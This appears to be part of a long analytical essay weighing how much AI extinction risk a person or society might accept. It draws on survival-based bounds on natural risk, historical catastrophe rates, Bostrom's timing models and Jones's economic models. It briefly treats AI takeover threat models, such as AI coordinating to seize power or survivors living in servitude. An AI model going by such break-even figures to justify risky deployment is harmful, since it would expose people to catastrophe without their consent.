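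Another reader objected to comparing recorded deaths with a guess. If the 3.7% is ten times too high, AI's share falls to about 6.5%, and if it is ten times too low, the share rises to 87%. The man replied that people can still compare an uncertain number with a well-established one, because the uncertain number may be wrong in either direction. That is reasonable for someone who has to act on a best estimate, but it gives weaker support to his claim that AI is his most likely cause of death, which would be false if the estimate were only two or three times too high.

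### What humanity's survival says about natural risks

Unlike ordinary causes of death, which kill people separately, some natural dangers could kill everyone together. The longest record for these dangers is the survival of the human species. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) used this record to work out how high the yearly risk of natural extinction could be.

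Their basic model assumes the same risk of extinction every year. Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would have been about one in ten. The researchers conclude that the true yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If they count the roughly 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

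Over thirty years, these three limits come to about 0.2%, 0.03% and 0.003%. A 10% risk over thirty years is about 1 in 285 a year, roughly fifty times the loosest limit. A species with a 1 in 285 risk of extinction each year would have less than one chance in a thousand of lasting 2,000 years.

Only survivors can look back, so people would find a record of survival even if extinction had been very likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by supposing that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their past. They then recalculated how well each extinction rate fits the record, counting only histories in which humans reach that step before dying out.

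The bias is small if the step could happen by chance at any time. Suppose extinction typically came after 1,000 years, while the step typically took a million. A few lucky populations would reach the step before dying out, but after only about 1,000 years on average, so their observers would look back on a short history. A history of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate. In this version of the model, the bias raises the upper limit on the extinction rate, at the strictest confidence level, from about 1 in 14,000 to at most 1 in 12,000.

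The argument fails if the step takes a fixed time. If nobody could have become a scientific observer in less than 200,000 years, all observers would see at least that much history, however dangerous the world had been. The result is nearly the same if early observers are possible but extremely unlikely. The researchers find such models implausible because cultural change depends partly on chance. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before modern human behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests the timing could have varied.

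Other records, which depend less on human survival, support the same conclusion. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 km across strike about once in 6 million years, and even a generous count of mass extinctions gives one per 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions fit less well. One estimate puts them at once in 17,000 years, which is slightly less often than the loosest limit but far more often than the two stricter ones. The stricter limits could hold only if most such eruptions left survivors. The largest eruption of the past 2 million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

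These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. They cannot rule out a high risk from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, since early humans faced none of these. As an example, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the lower end of his range would imply an extinction risk that year more than four times the loosest of these limits. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, but the example shows that a human-made danger could easily exceed all natural ones combined. Someone who accepts a 10% risk of extinction because an asteroid could strike anyway is accepting a risk thousands of times higher than the asteroid's.

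### How often disasters have killed much of humanity

Disasters that kill many people but leave most of humanity alive are far more common than extinctions. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He found eleven events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade, which puts the rate of such events at about 2% a year.

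Events that killed ten times as many people happened about a tenth as often. This puts the rate of events that kill at least 10% of humanity at around 0.2% a year, or about a 6% chance over thirty years. If catastrophe is defined this way, a forecast of 10% over thirty years is less than twice the historical rate, so it is not a very unusual forecast for nuclear war and pandemics together.

Both the data and the fitted curve have limits. Recorded disasters increase in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably in part because people kept better records. The period since about 1950 has been calm. The looser list, which includes events that killed as little as 0.1% of humanity, has nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century and one of each in the second half. Steinhardt thinks famines declined because food production improved, and that this decline may last.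 He is less confident about the decline in wars.

The curve also cannot continue unchanged to extinction. It would put the chance of an event that kills everyone at 1 in 5,000 a year, almost three times the loosest upper limit estimated from how long humanity has survived. At least for the dangers our ancestors faced, the risk must fall more steeply at the highest death tolls.

The historical rate is less reassuring when death tolls are also compared. A 6% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity gives a person about a 0.6% chance of dying in it, while a 10% chance of extinction gives her a 10% chance of dying, about seventeen times as high.

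Steinhardt does not think these rates are enough to determine future risk. New technologies have appeared throughout history without causing a disaster on this scale, so novelty alone is a weak reason to expect one. He looks instead for features common among past causes of mass death. Pathogens replicate and spread, and armies coordinate to seize land or power. Engineered pathogens can also replicate and spread, and he argues that AI could do both that and coordinate to seize power.

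### Buffon's negligible risk

In 1777, the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon used ordinary mortality to decide which risks people can ignore. He reasoned that a man of 56 does not fear dying on any given day (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, 2010). His mortality tables put the odds against such a man dying within 24 hours at 10,189 to 1 (*Supercentenarian paradox*, 2022). Buffon concluded that people can treat an event as practically impossible if its probability is no more than about 1 in 10,000.

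Buffon applied this rule to the St. Petersburg game, a gambling puzzle. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each tail before that. The average prize is mathematically infinite because very long runs of tails pay so much, yet nobody would pay much to play. Buffon explained this partly by treating those runs as impossible. He had a child play 2,048 trial games, and none lasted more than nine tosses. The historian of mathematics Oscar Sheynin takes this as a sign that people can often neglect chances well above 1 in 10,000, and argues in *Theory of Probability. An Elementary Treatise against a Historical Background* (2018) that no single threshold suits every circumstance.

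Buffon's benchmark has also changed. An American aged 56 now has a 0.61% chance of dying within a year, or about 1 in 60,000 on an average day. The daily risk doesn't reach 1 in 10,000 until about the age of 78. If the threshold for a negligible risk followed the mortality of 56-year-olds, medical progress alone would have cut it to a sixth of its original level, even though the consequences of an accident had not changed.

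A more serious problem is that the rule's result depends on the length of time considered. A 10% risk spread evenly over thirty years is only about 1 in 104,000 a day, roughly a tenth of Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so he could ignore it each day. He could also ignore a daily risk at the threshold itself, which would give him a two-in-three chance of dying within thirty years. The rule might serve for a single decision about tomorrow, but it can't justify a policy that exposes people to the same risk for decades.

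An eighteenth-century reader of Buffon accepted that people ignore the daily risk of death but attributed this to thoughtlessness. He asked whether anyone would feel at ease if a public lottery were about to choose one victim from 10,000 tickets. The man of 56 can do little about his chance of dying today, so he would gain nothing by worrying, but he could refuse to enter the lottery.

The number of people exposed matters too. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* recounts that in 1939 the French mathematician Émile Borel set the negligible probability at 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the Earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos. The exact values are hard to defend, but a threshold that shrinks with scale makes sense. If each of 8 billion people faced a separate 1-in-10,000 risk of death on the same day, about 800,000 of them would die.

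### "I face this much risk anyway"

A 50-year-old American has a 37% chance of dying within thirty years. Adding a 10% risk of death from a catastrophe would lower her chance of surviving that period from 63% to about 57%. In general, a new risk p reduces a baseline chance of survival s to s × (1 − p). Her chance falls by fewer percentage points than a younger person's would, because she is more likely to die of something else in that time.

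The inference would also justify far too much risk. If she accepts one 10% gamble because of the risk she already faces, her existing risk rises, so the same reasoning supports a second gamble even more strongly. After five gambles, she would have run a 41% chance of dying in a catastrophe without ever needing a benefit to justify it.

She can make the new risk look as small as she likes by choosing a distant enough date, even though the years she stands to lose stay the same. The risk adds 6.3 percentage points to her chance of dying within thirty years, but almost nothing to her chance of dying within seventy, since she would almost certainly be dead by then anyway.

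Baseline risks also differ widely between groups. According to Arias and colleagues, about 30% of American Indian and Alaska Native people aged 35 would die before 65 at 2024 death rates, compared with about 6% of Asian Americans. Few people would agree that new dangers are most acceptable when imposed on those who already die youngest, but that would follow if a high baseline made a new risk more acceptable. A 50-year-old woman makes a similar mistake if she uses her own risk of death to judge a catastrophe that would also kill children, because a ten-year-old has almost seventy years left on average.

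Comparing a new danger with a familiar one can still help people judge its size. The young man in Britain compared AI with ordinary mortality to argue that the danger deserved more attention from people alive today. Someone else might conclude from the same 41% that AI was just one more way to die. The comparison supports neither conclusion, because it leaves out what each person could do about the risk and what they would have to give up to do it.

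Baseline mortality does become a reason to gamble if success would lower it. Suppose that success would raise a person's chance of surviving the next thirty years from s to s′. Taking the gamble then improves her overall chance of surviving them only if

p < 1 − s/s′.

If success would halve a person's death rate at every age, the highest risk she could take without lowering her chance of surviving the next thirty years is 2.7% at age 20, 7% at 35, 21% at 50 and 65% at 65. A 10% risk would therefore improve that chance for the 50- and 65-year-olds and reduce it for the 20- and 35-year-olds. Even if success prevented all ordinary deaths for thirty years, the 20-year-old should refuse a 10% risk on this test, because her ordinary chance of dying in that time is only 5.2%. She might still accept if she cares about what happens after she turns 50, since most of her ordinary risk of death comes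 after that age.

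## Models of one person's life expectancy

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) examines when, if ever, people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI with abilities far beyond any human's. It counts all the years a person can expect to live. A measure based only on her chance of surviving the next thirty years would leave out the later years, which hold nearly all the benefit if success might cure ageing. The paper takes a person-affecting view, giving no weight to people who might be born later, although much of Bostrom's earlier work argued from their interests.

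Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, she can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation might kill her at once, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. He argues that people alive today are in her position, because about 170,000 of them die every day and the rest will die within decades. He prefers this comparison to the one other writers had made with Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for nothing.

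The patient has to decide whether to have the operation, and whether to have it now or wait for a more skilful surgeon. Reasons for having it at some point may not justify having it now.

### Launching now or never

Suppose a person has L₀ years left on average without superintelligence, and L₁ years after a successful launch. If the launch kills everyone immediately with probability p, she can expect (1 − p) × L₁ years. Launching therefore raises her life expectancy if p is below 1 − L₀/L₁.

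Bostrom writes the same condition with yearly death rates, m0 before the launch and m1 after it, because average remaining life is 1/m when the death rate is constant. He also gives each year a quality weight, q0 before and q1 after. The break-even risk is then

1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

He sets remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). For life after success, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's death rate at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years of life. If life is equally good before and after, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. At that risk, a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 years expected without superintelligence.

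In a second case, success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself proves hard to treat. The break-even risk falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It rises to 67% if life after success is also twice as good.

At a 10% risk, a much smaller benefit is enough. Taking the risk leaves her life expectancy unchanged when 0.9 × L₁ = 40, or L₁ ≈ 44.4 years. It therefore raises her life expectancy if success would add more than about 4.4 years to the average life.

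She may doubt that even this much would follow. Suppose a launch that doesn't kill her has only a small chance of giving her 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves her with the 40 she already had. With a 10% risk of death, she still breaks even if that chance is 0.33%. If a thousand people took this gamble separately, a hundred would die at once, about 897 would live as long as they would have anyway, and three would live for 1,400 years. They would still average 40 years each. Many people would refuse, which is consistent if they don't think one person's extra 1,360 years makes up for 34 people losing 40 years each.

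### Launching now or later

Nobody has to choose between launching today and giving up for good. In Bostrom's timing model, people can wait while researchers make the system safer, but some of them die of ordinary causes in the meantime. The yearly death rate before launch is 1/40, or 2.5%. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls steadily at a rate r. If the launch comes after t years, a person's life expectancy is

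E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p₀·e^(−rt))/m1.

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Differentiating at t = 0 shows that waiting at least briefly raises her life expectancy if

r > [m0 × (1 − p₀) − m1]/p₀.

With a 10% risk, the right-hand side is (0.0225 − 0.0007)/0.1, or about 0.22. If she waits a year, she has a 2.5% chance of dying first and losing a 90% chance of a long life, which lowers her chance of getting one by about 2.25 percentage points. The wait is still worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe falls from 10% to below about 7.8% over the year, a relative fall of 22%. A wait of a few weeks is worthwhile if the risk falls slightly more slowly, at about 20% a year, and the yearly figures below use this lower threshold.

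Bostrom's tables skip from a starting risk of 5% to one of 20%, but his formula gives these results for 10%:

| Fall in risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 10% | 1,260 years |
| 20% | 5 weeks | 9.8% | 1,260 years |
| 30% | 1.3 years | 6.4% | 1,271 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 3.4% | 1,302 years |
| 90% | 1.0 year | 1.0% | 1,353 years |

If the risk halves every year, launching at once gives her 42 fewer years of expected life than waiting about a year and a half. That difference is more than she can expect to live if nobody ever launches. Launching at once still gives her more than 1,200 more expected years than never launching, so comparing those two options isn't enough to show that she should take a 10% risk today.

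Waits are longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a starting risk of 50% justifies a wait of 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but only 1.7 years if it falls by 90%. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Waiting also becomes harder to justify as the risk gets smaller. Once the risk is down to 5%, it has to fall by more than about 37% a year to make more waiting worthwhile.

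All these results depend on the 2.5% death rate, which is too high. An average of 40 remaining years implies 2.5% a year only if people are equally likely to die at every age, but death rates are low for decades and then climb. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, in a population of about 8 billion, comes to roughly 0.8% a year. The loss from waiting depends on how many people die during the wait, so the model overstates that loss about threefold for the world as a whole. With a death rate of 0.8%, waiting is worthwhile if a 10% risk falls by more than about 6% a year, so fairly slow progress in safety would justify a delay.

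### Old and young, sick and healthy

Bostrom discusses differences between individuals qualitatively. He argues that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch because they are less likely to survive a delay, and that people whose lives are poor or miserable should too because they have less to lose.

American death rates in 2024 show how large the differences are. The last two columns apply Bostrom's reasoning to a 10% risk. The third column shows how many extra years of life success must bring for launching to be better than never launching. The fourth shows how fast the risk must fall for waiting to be worthwhile if success brings 1,400 years of life. It uses each person's average death rate over the next ten years.

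| Age now | Average years left | Extra years needed | Yearly fall in risk that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59.7 | 6.6 | 0.1% |
| 35 | 45.6 | 5.1 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 32.0 | 3.6 | 4.3% |
| 65 | 19.7 | 2.2 | 15% |

A 20-year-old's death rate is already almost as low as success would make it, so she gains very little by hurrying. She needs the cure before she grows old, and almost any progress in safety until then is worth waiting for. A 65-year-old should wait only if the risk falls by about 15% a year.

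Serious illness makes an even bigger difference. A patient with an average of two years left, and a constant risk of dying, has a 22% chance of dying within six months, more than twice the entire 10% risk of catastrophe. Launching today would maximise her own life expectancy, even if six more months of work would make the launch perfectly safe.

The same launch date would apply to all these people. Bostrom argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would bring the launch forward, since the sick and the old have less time to wait. He also considers an opposing view, which he calls the "full cup", that a person who has lived about seventy years has had a full life and gains little from more years. On that view, the young have the most to lose from an early launch, and the best date is much later.

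Bostrom rejects the "full cup" view because he thinks people who hold it are picturing the illness and loneliness that often come with old age, which success would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, and the people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted the time. The study is good evidence that life after seventy still matters to people, but it can't show whether anyone would value her nine-hundredth year as much as her fortieth.

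People also care about how long others live. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, while her grandchildren may want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom thinks these wishes might roughly cancel out.

### Discounting, quality and the value of extra years

The 97% figure treats a year of life in the thirtieth century as equal to next year. Bostrom relaxes this in three ways. He discounts later years, usually by 3% a year, to represent people who simply care less about the distant future. He lets life after success be twice as good as life now. He also lets extra life lose value as a person has more of it, using the formula

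u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where x is the discounted, quality-weighted number of years she can expect and γ is the risk aversion coefficient. His main value for γ is 0.26, which he takes from studies in health economics.

Applied to launching now rather than never, these formulas give the following break-even risks:

| Assumptions | Success brings 1,400 years | Success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
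| All years count equally | 97% | 33% |
| 3% discount | 44% | 15% |
| 3% discount, γ = 0.26 | 35% | 11% |
| 3% discount, γ = 0.26, life twice as good | 61% | 47% |

A modest discount rate cuts the headline figure by more than half. Accepting the 10% risk is still far better than never launching if success cures ageing. If success adds only twenty years and doesn't make life better, the highest acceptable risk is barely above 10% (third row), and a 5% discount rate would lower it to about 8%. Someone who accepts a 10% risk to live longer is therefore relying on either a cure for ageing or a much better life.

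These adjustments affect timing less. At a 10% risk, progress of about 20% a year is needed to justify waiting. A 3% discount lowers this to 17%, because the centuries after a successful launch lose much of their value. If life after success is also twice as good, the figure rises to 29%, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life.

However good that life might be, it can't always justify an immediate launch. As the prize grows, a person's main concern becomes reaching it at all. With a discount rate ρ, she should wait if the risk is above

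(m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r),

no matter how large the prize. If the discount is 3% and the risk halves every year, this limit is about 7%. A person facing a 10% risk should then wait even for an infinitely good life.

Bostrom introduces γ because he doubts that people value all years equally. He writes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them. With γ at 0.26, a person would turn down the coin flip but still accept up to a 40% risk of death to double her remaining life. Many people would probably find that risk far too high.

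Suppose a person would accept at most a 2% risk of death to double her remaining life. Under the same formula, with no discounting or change in quality, the highest risk she should accept for 1,400 years is almost exactly 10%. Anyone more cautious than her should refuse the 10% gamble even if success were sure to cure ageing. Bostrom concludes that substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change his results, but he tests values of γ only up to 0.35. The person in this example has a γ of about 0.97. The economist Charles Jones, whose work Bostrom cites, also found that the answer for a whole society depends heavily on how fast extra benefits lose value.

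### Pausing after the system exists

Researchers may learn more about safety once they can study the actual system, so Bostrom also lets the pace of progress vary. In one scenario, the system is ready now and its risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months. The rate then drops to 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that.

With his usual discount, quality and γ, the best pause is 3.6 months for a system that starts at a 5% risk and 1.3 years for one that starts at 20%. By the same formulas, the best pause for a system at 10% is 3.6 months, which would lower the risk to about 7%. If the death rate doubles during the pause, perhaps because weaker AI systems help people build weapons, the best pause at 20% falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

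Based on these results, Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the dangerous system quickly and then pausing before they deploy it widely. Suppose the system would normally arrive in five years, its risk starts at 20%, and that risk falls by only 5% a year until it arrives. If people could speed up its arrival, the best plan in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and then launch it, 3.7 years before it would otherwise have been ready.

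The case for speed depends on the burst of progress at the start of the pause, which Bostrom assumes rather than measures. Hurrying might also make the first system more dangerous, and the model has no term for this. Developers cannot count on being able to stop, either. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead of its rivals, and he lists many ways a pause could fail, such as work moving to less careful countries or into military programmes, or a temporary ban becoming permanent.

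Safety tests add a further reason to pause. In the version with tests, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, and its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%, and a system with risk r fails with probability r. People can then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

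In the first of Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In the second, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected utility rises in both scenarios, in the second because people stop delaying the launch of systems that are probably safe enough.

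Such tests would be little help to someone whose limit is 10%. If a system is equally likely to have a risk of 10% or 20%, passing one test raises the probability that the risk is 10% only from 50% to 53%. Bostrom acknowledges that the tests are much better at picking out terrible systems than at telling moderate risks apart.

### Other medicine and endless delay

The surgery comparison assumes the patient has no other treatment. Several readers objected that medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence, and that the main results ignore this possibility. Bostrom does model it, by letting the death rate fall to the level that gives a 1,400-year life expectancy as soon as the system exists. In the first scenario, with a starting risk of 20%, the best pause stays at 1.3 years with a 3% discount rate but rises to 5.1 years with a 1.5% rate.

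The prospect of medicine that slows aging might be enough to justify a longer wait. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, waiting fifty years for a safe launch would lead to roughly as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely better longevity medicine is, though he agrees that it could considerably postpone the best date for launching superintelligence. In reply to readers, he wrote that progress against ageing has been slow so far and that getting treatments to most of the world would be difficult. He agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good way to reduce the harm of waiting, and said that AI short of superintelligence might help develop it.

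The case for launching superintelligence depends heavily on how likely a person is to get the same lifespan without it. In the earlier calculation, a launch with a 10% risk of catastrophe beat never launching if surviving it gave people just a 0.33% chance of living 1,400 years. If a person gives ordinary medicine a 30% chance of bringing her that lifespan in time, the launch needs a chance of at least 34%. She can credit superintelligence only with how much it raises her chance of a cure, not with the cure's full value.

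The basic model doesn't justify delaying forever, although another reader argued that it might. If the best choice today is to wait three years, the best choice next year is to wait two more, because the risk falls during the first year. The reader reasoned that people next year would have just as many years left on average, so the best choice might again be to wait three years. That problem would arise if safety failed to improve as forecast, because people would then be waiting for progress that never came.

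Bostrom describes two other ways a launch could keep being postponed. People may put off a frightening decision each time the launch date arrives. Or the people in charge may always be too young and healthy to want a launch soon. By the time they are old enough to want one, a younger group with its own reasons to wait may have replaced them. He expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, but thinks it could happen if a single company or an international body controlled the decision.

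### What the 97% figure means

In Bostrom's simple model, launching AI would raise life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe up to 97%, if his assumptions hold. He told a critic that he doesn't offer 97% as an acceptable risk, and that describing it that way would be highly misleading. His paper is easy to misread on this point, since the table containing the figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The model leaves out most of what people might object to. Under it, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years rates about the same as never launching.

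The 97% refers to human extinction. Bostrom suggests that the tolerable risk of losing control of a superintelligence could be higher still, because some people might survive. Whether it is higher depends on how the survivors would live. Several readers pointed out that they might live in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. The model includes no outcome worse than immediate death.

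The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculation counts people's well-being but ignores most of their preferences, including Haggstrom's own concern for future generations. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept any risk of an AI apocalypse, even 1%, in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom's estimates of γ don't refute it, since they measure only how people value their own years. Haggstrom is shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he worries that policymakers or the heads of AI companies will treat the results as advice.

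Bostrom replied to similar complaints that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. He thinks that it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. The paper states that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

Even a modest concern for future generations can change the best time to launch when the risk of extinction is 10%. In Bostrom's timing model, if that risk falls by a tenth each year, a person who cares only about her own years should want an immediate launch, which gives her a life expectancy of 1,260 years. If she would give up a tenth of that for the sake of people not yet born, she could wait about 6.6 years, by which time the risk would have halved to 5%.

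## Economic models of a society's choice

Economists often model a decision made for everyone as the choice of a social planner, who adds up a population's well-being over time and picks the option with the highest expected total. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones used such a planner to ask how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for AI's possible benefits. Bostrom's calculations were mostly about extra years of life, whereas Jones starts with extra wealth and then adds longer lives, so a reader can see how much each contributes to the result.

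### When to switch off a dangerous source of growth

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as it runs, and running it brings a yearly extinction risk δ. The planner chooses the number of years, T. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then live at the new level of consumption for good. If u(c) is the utility of a year at consumption c, and being dead has a utility of 0, the planner maximises

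e^(−δT) × u(c₀·e^(gT)).

One more year of AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g but brings a chance δ of losing everything. She should stop when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at the consumption level c* where

v(c*) = g/δ, with v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. The value of a statistical life there is around $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 for each remaining year, and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year.

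The answer depends on how quickly v rises as people get richer, which depends on the risk aversion coefficient γ. In Jones's model, γ describes how quickly extra consumption within a year loses value, whereas in Bostrom's it describes how quickly extra life loses value. Jones's model counts each extra year of life in full, however many years a person has already had. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds as much utility to a rich person's life as to a poor person's.

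Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, and the yearly extinction risk is 1%. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10, so the planner should run AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, people must first become 55 times richer. This takes 40 years, over which the total extinction risk is 33%. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

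If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never switch AI on. The two estimates of yearly risk lead to opposite policies, although they differ only by a factor of two, far less than the forecasters' estimates of catastrophe do. Oddly, if the yearly risk were only 0.1%, the planner following this rule would run AI for 940 years and accept a total risk of 61%, because each further year would add so little risk.

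A higher γ makes the planner much more cautious. At a yearly risk of 1% and a γ of 2, she runs AI for four and a half years, which makes people 57% richer at a total risk of 4%. A γ of 3 roughly halves these figures. Jones's rule implies that a planner with a γ of 2 would never choose a total risk above about 5.4%, whatever the growth rate or the yearly risk.

### Accepting or refusing a single gamble

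Jones's second model resembles Aaronson's bargain because the whole extinction risk falls on the day society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. The death rate either stays the same or halves, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years. The break-even risk is 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is total welfare if society adopts AI and survives.

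| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, the planner refuses a 10% risk if AI only makes people richer, even infinitely richer, but easily accepts it if AI also halves the death rate. With a γ close to 1, she accepts it in every case.

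Jones finds the results for γ at or below 1 unappealing, because a planner with such a γ would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a pseudonymous blogger's post, puts people's measured γ at around 1.5, between the values in the first two rows. With that γ and no change in death rates, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of 10.3% for fast growth and 16.7% for infinite consumption. Because the fast-growth figure is so close to 10%, a small difference in γ could change whether a 10% risk is worth taking.

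Jones doesn't claim to know whether society should stop developing AI, and he describes the yearly risks in his first model as "completely made up". His table shows that someone who accepts a 10% risk has to believe in either a low γ or a real prospect of longer lives. It doesn't establish whether AI would lengthen lives, how likely extinction is, or whether a planner may take this gamble for people who would refuse it. The planner also treats a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten, and Jones notes that many people would dispute this.

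### Why longer life outweighs unlimited wealth

With a γ of 2 and today's consumption set at 1, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c. Today it is 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. If the economy would otherwise not grow, that gain justifies a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would also eventually bring utility close to 7. At the planner's discount rate, ordinary growth provides half of the possible gain, so the limit falls to 7.1%. If consumption grows by 10% a year instead of becoming infinite at once, the gain arrives more slowly and the limit falls further, to 4.9%.

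No such ceiling applies to extra years of life. Jones says they are "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change how many years people live. His planner discounts the future at an effective rate of 2% a year, made up of the 1% death rate and another 1% that combines impatience with the birth rate. At that rate, an endless stream of equally good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years today. Halving the death rate lowers the effective rate to 1.5%, and the same stream is then worth about 67 years. That gain alone justifies a 25% risk of extinction, even if nobody becomes richer.

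A much smaller medical gain would make a 10% risk acceptable. With a γ of 2 and fast growth, the death rate has to fall by just over a tenth, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to about 112. With a γ of 3, it has to fall by about a sixth, which would raise life expectancy to about 120. Someone who thinks AI would give everyone at least this large a gain can reject nearly all of the argument from wealth and still accept the risk under Jones's assumptions.

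The gains also have to come quickly. In the model, the death rate falls on the day society adopts AI. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a reason to expect a delay. Many economic tasks depend on a chain of steps, and AI can't speed up the whole chain much until it has taken over nearly every step. But damage to a single step can do great harm, so the dangers may arrive before most of the benefits. If the benefits in the 2023 model came twenty years after the risk, the limit for a γ of 2 would fall from 29% to 21% if AI lengthens lives, and from 4.9% to 2.3% if it doesn't.

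Part of the benefit Jones attributes to longer life comes from a larger population. He keeps the birth rate constant, so the population grows faster when fewer people die, and his planner values each additional person as much as those already alive. harsimony points out that a technology that increased the population fast enough would then justify almost any risk. The post compares several ways of valuing population for an AI that raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The highest acceptable risk is 52% if each additional person counts fully, 36% if value rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% if the value of each additional person falls faster still. Jones's original model gives 30%.

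The 36% figure is hard to defend. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a planner who applied the logarithm to extinction would regard it as infinitely bad and accept no risk of it. The post avoids this by giving extinction a utility of zero. But the spread from 8% to 52% still shows that a planner can't say whether a 10% risk is too high without first deciding how to value people not yet born.

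### How patience changes the limit

A planner who cares more about the distant future might seem bound to accept less risk of losing it. That is true in Jones's model when AI brings only wealth. He lowered the part of the discount rate that doesn't depend on deaths from 1% to −0.45%, which is possible because the birth rate counts against impatience. The break-even risks for infinite consumption changed as follows:

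| γ | Death rate unchanged: usual discounting | Death rate unchanged: less discounting | Death rate halved: usual discounting | Death rate halved: less discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

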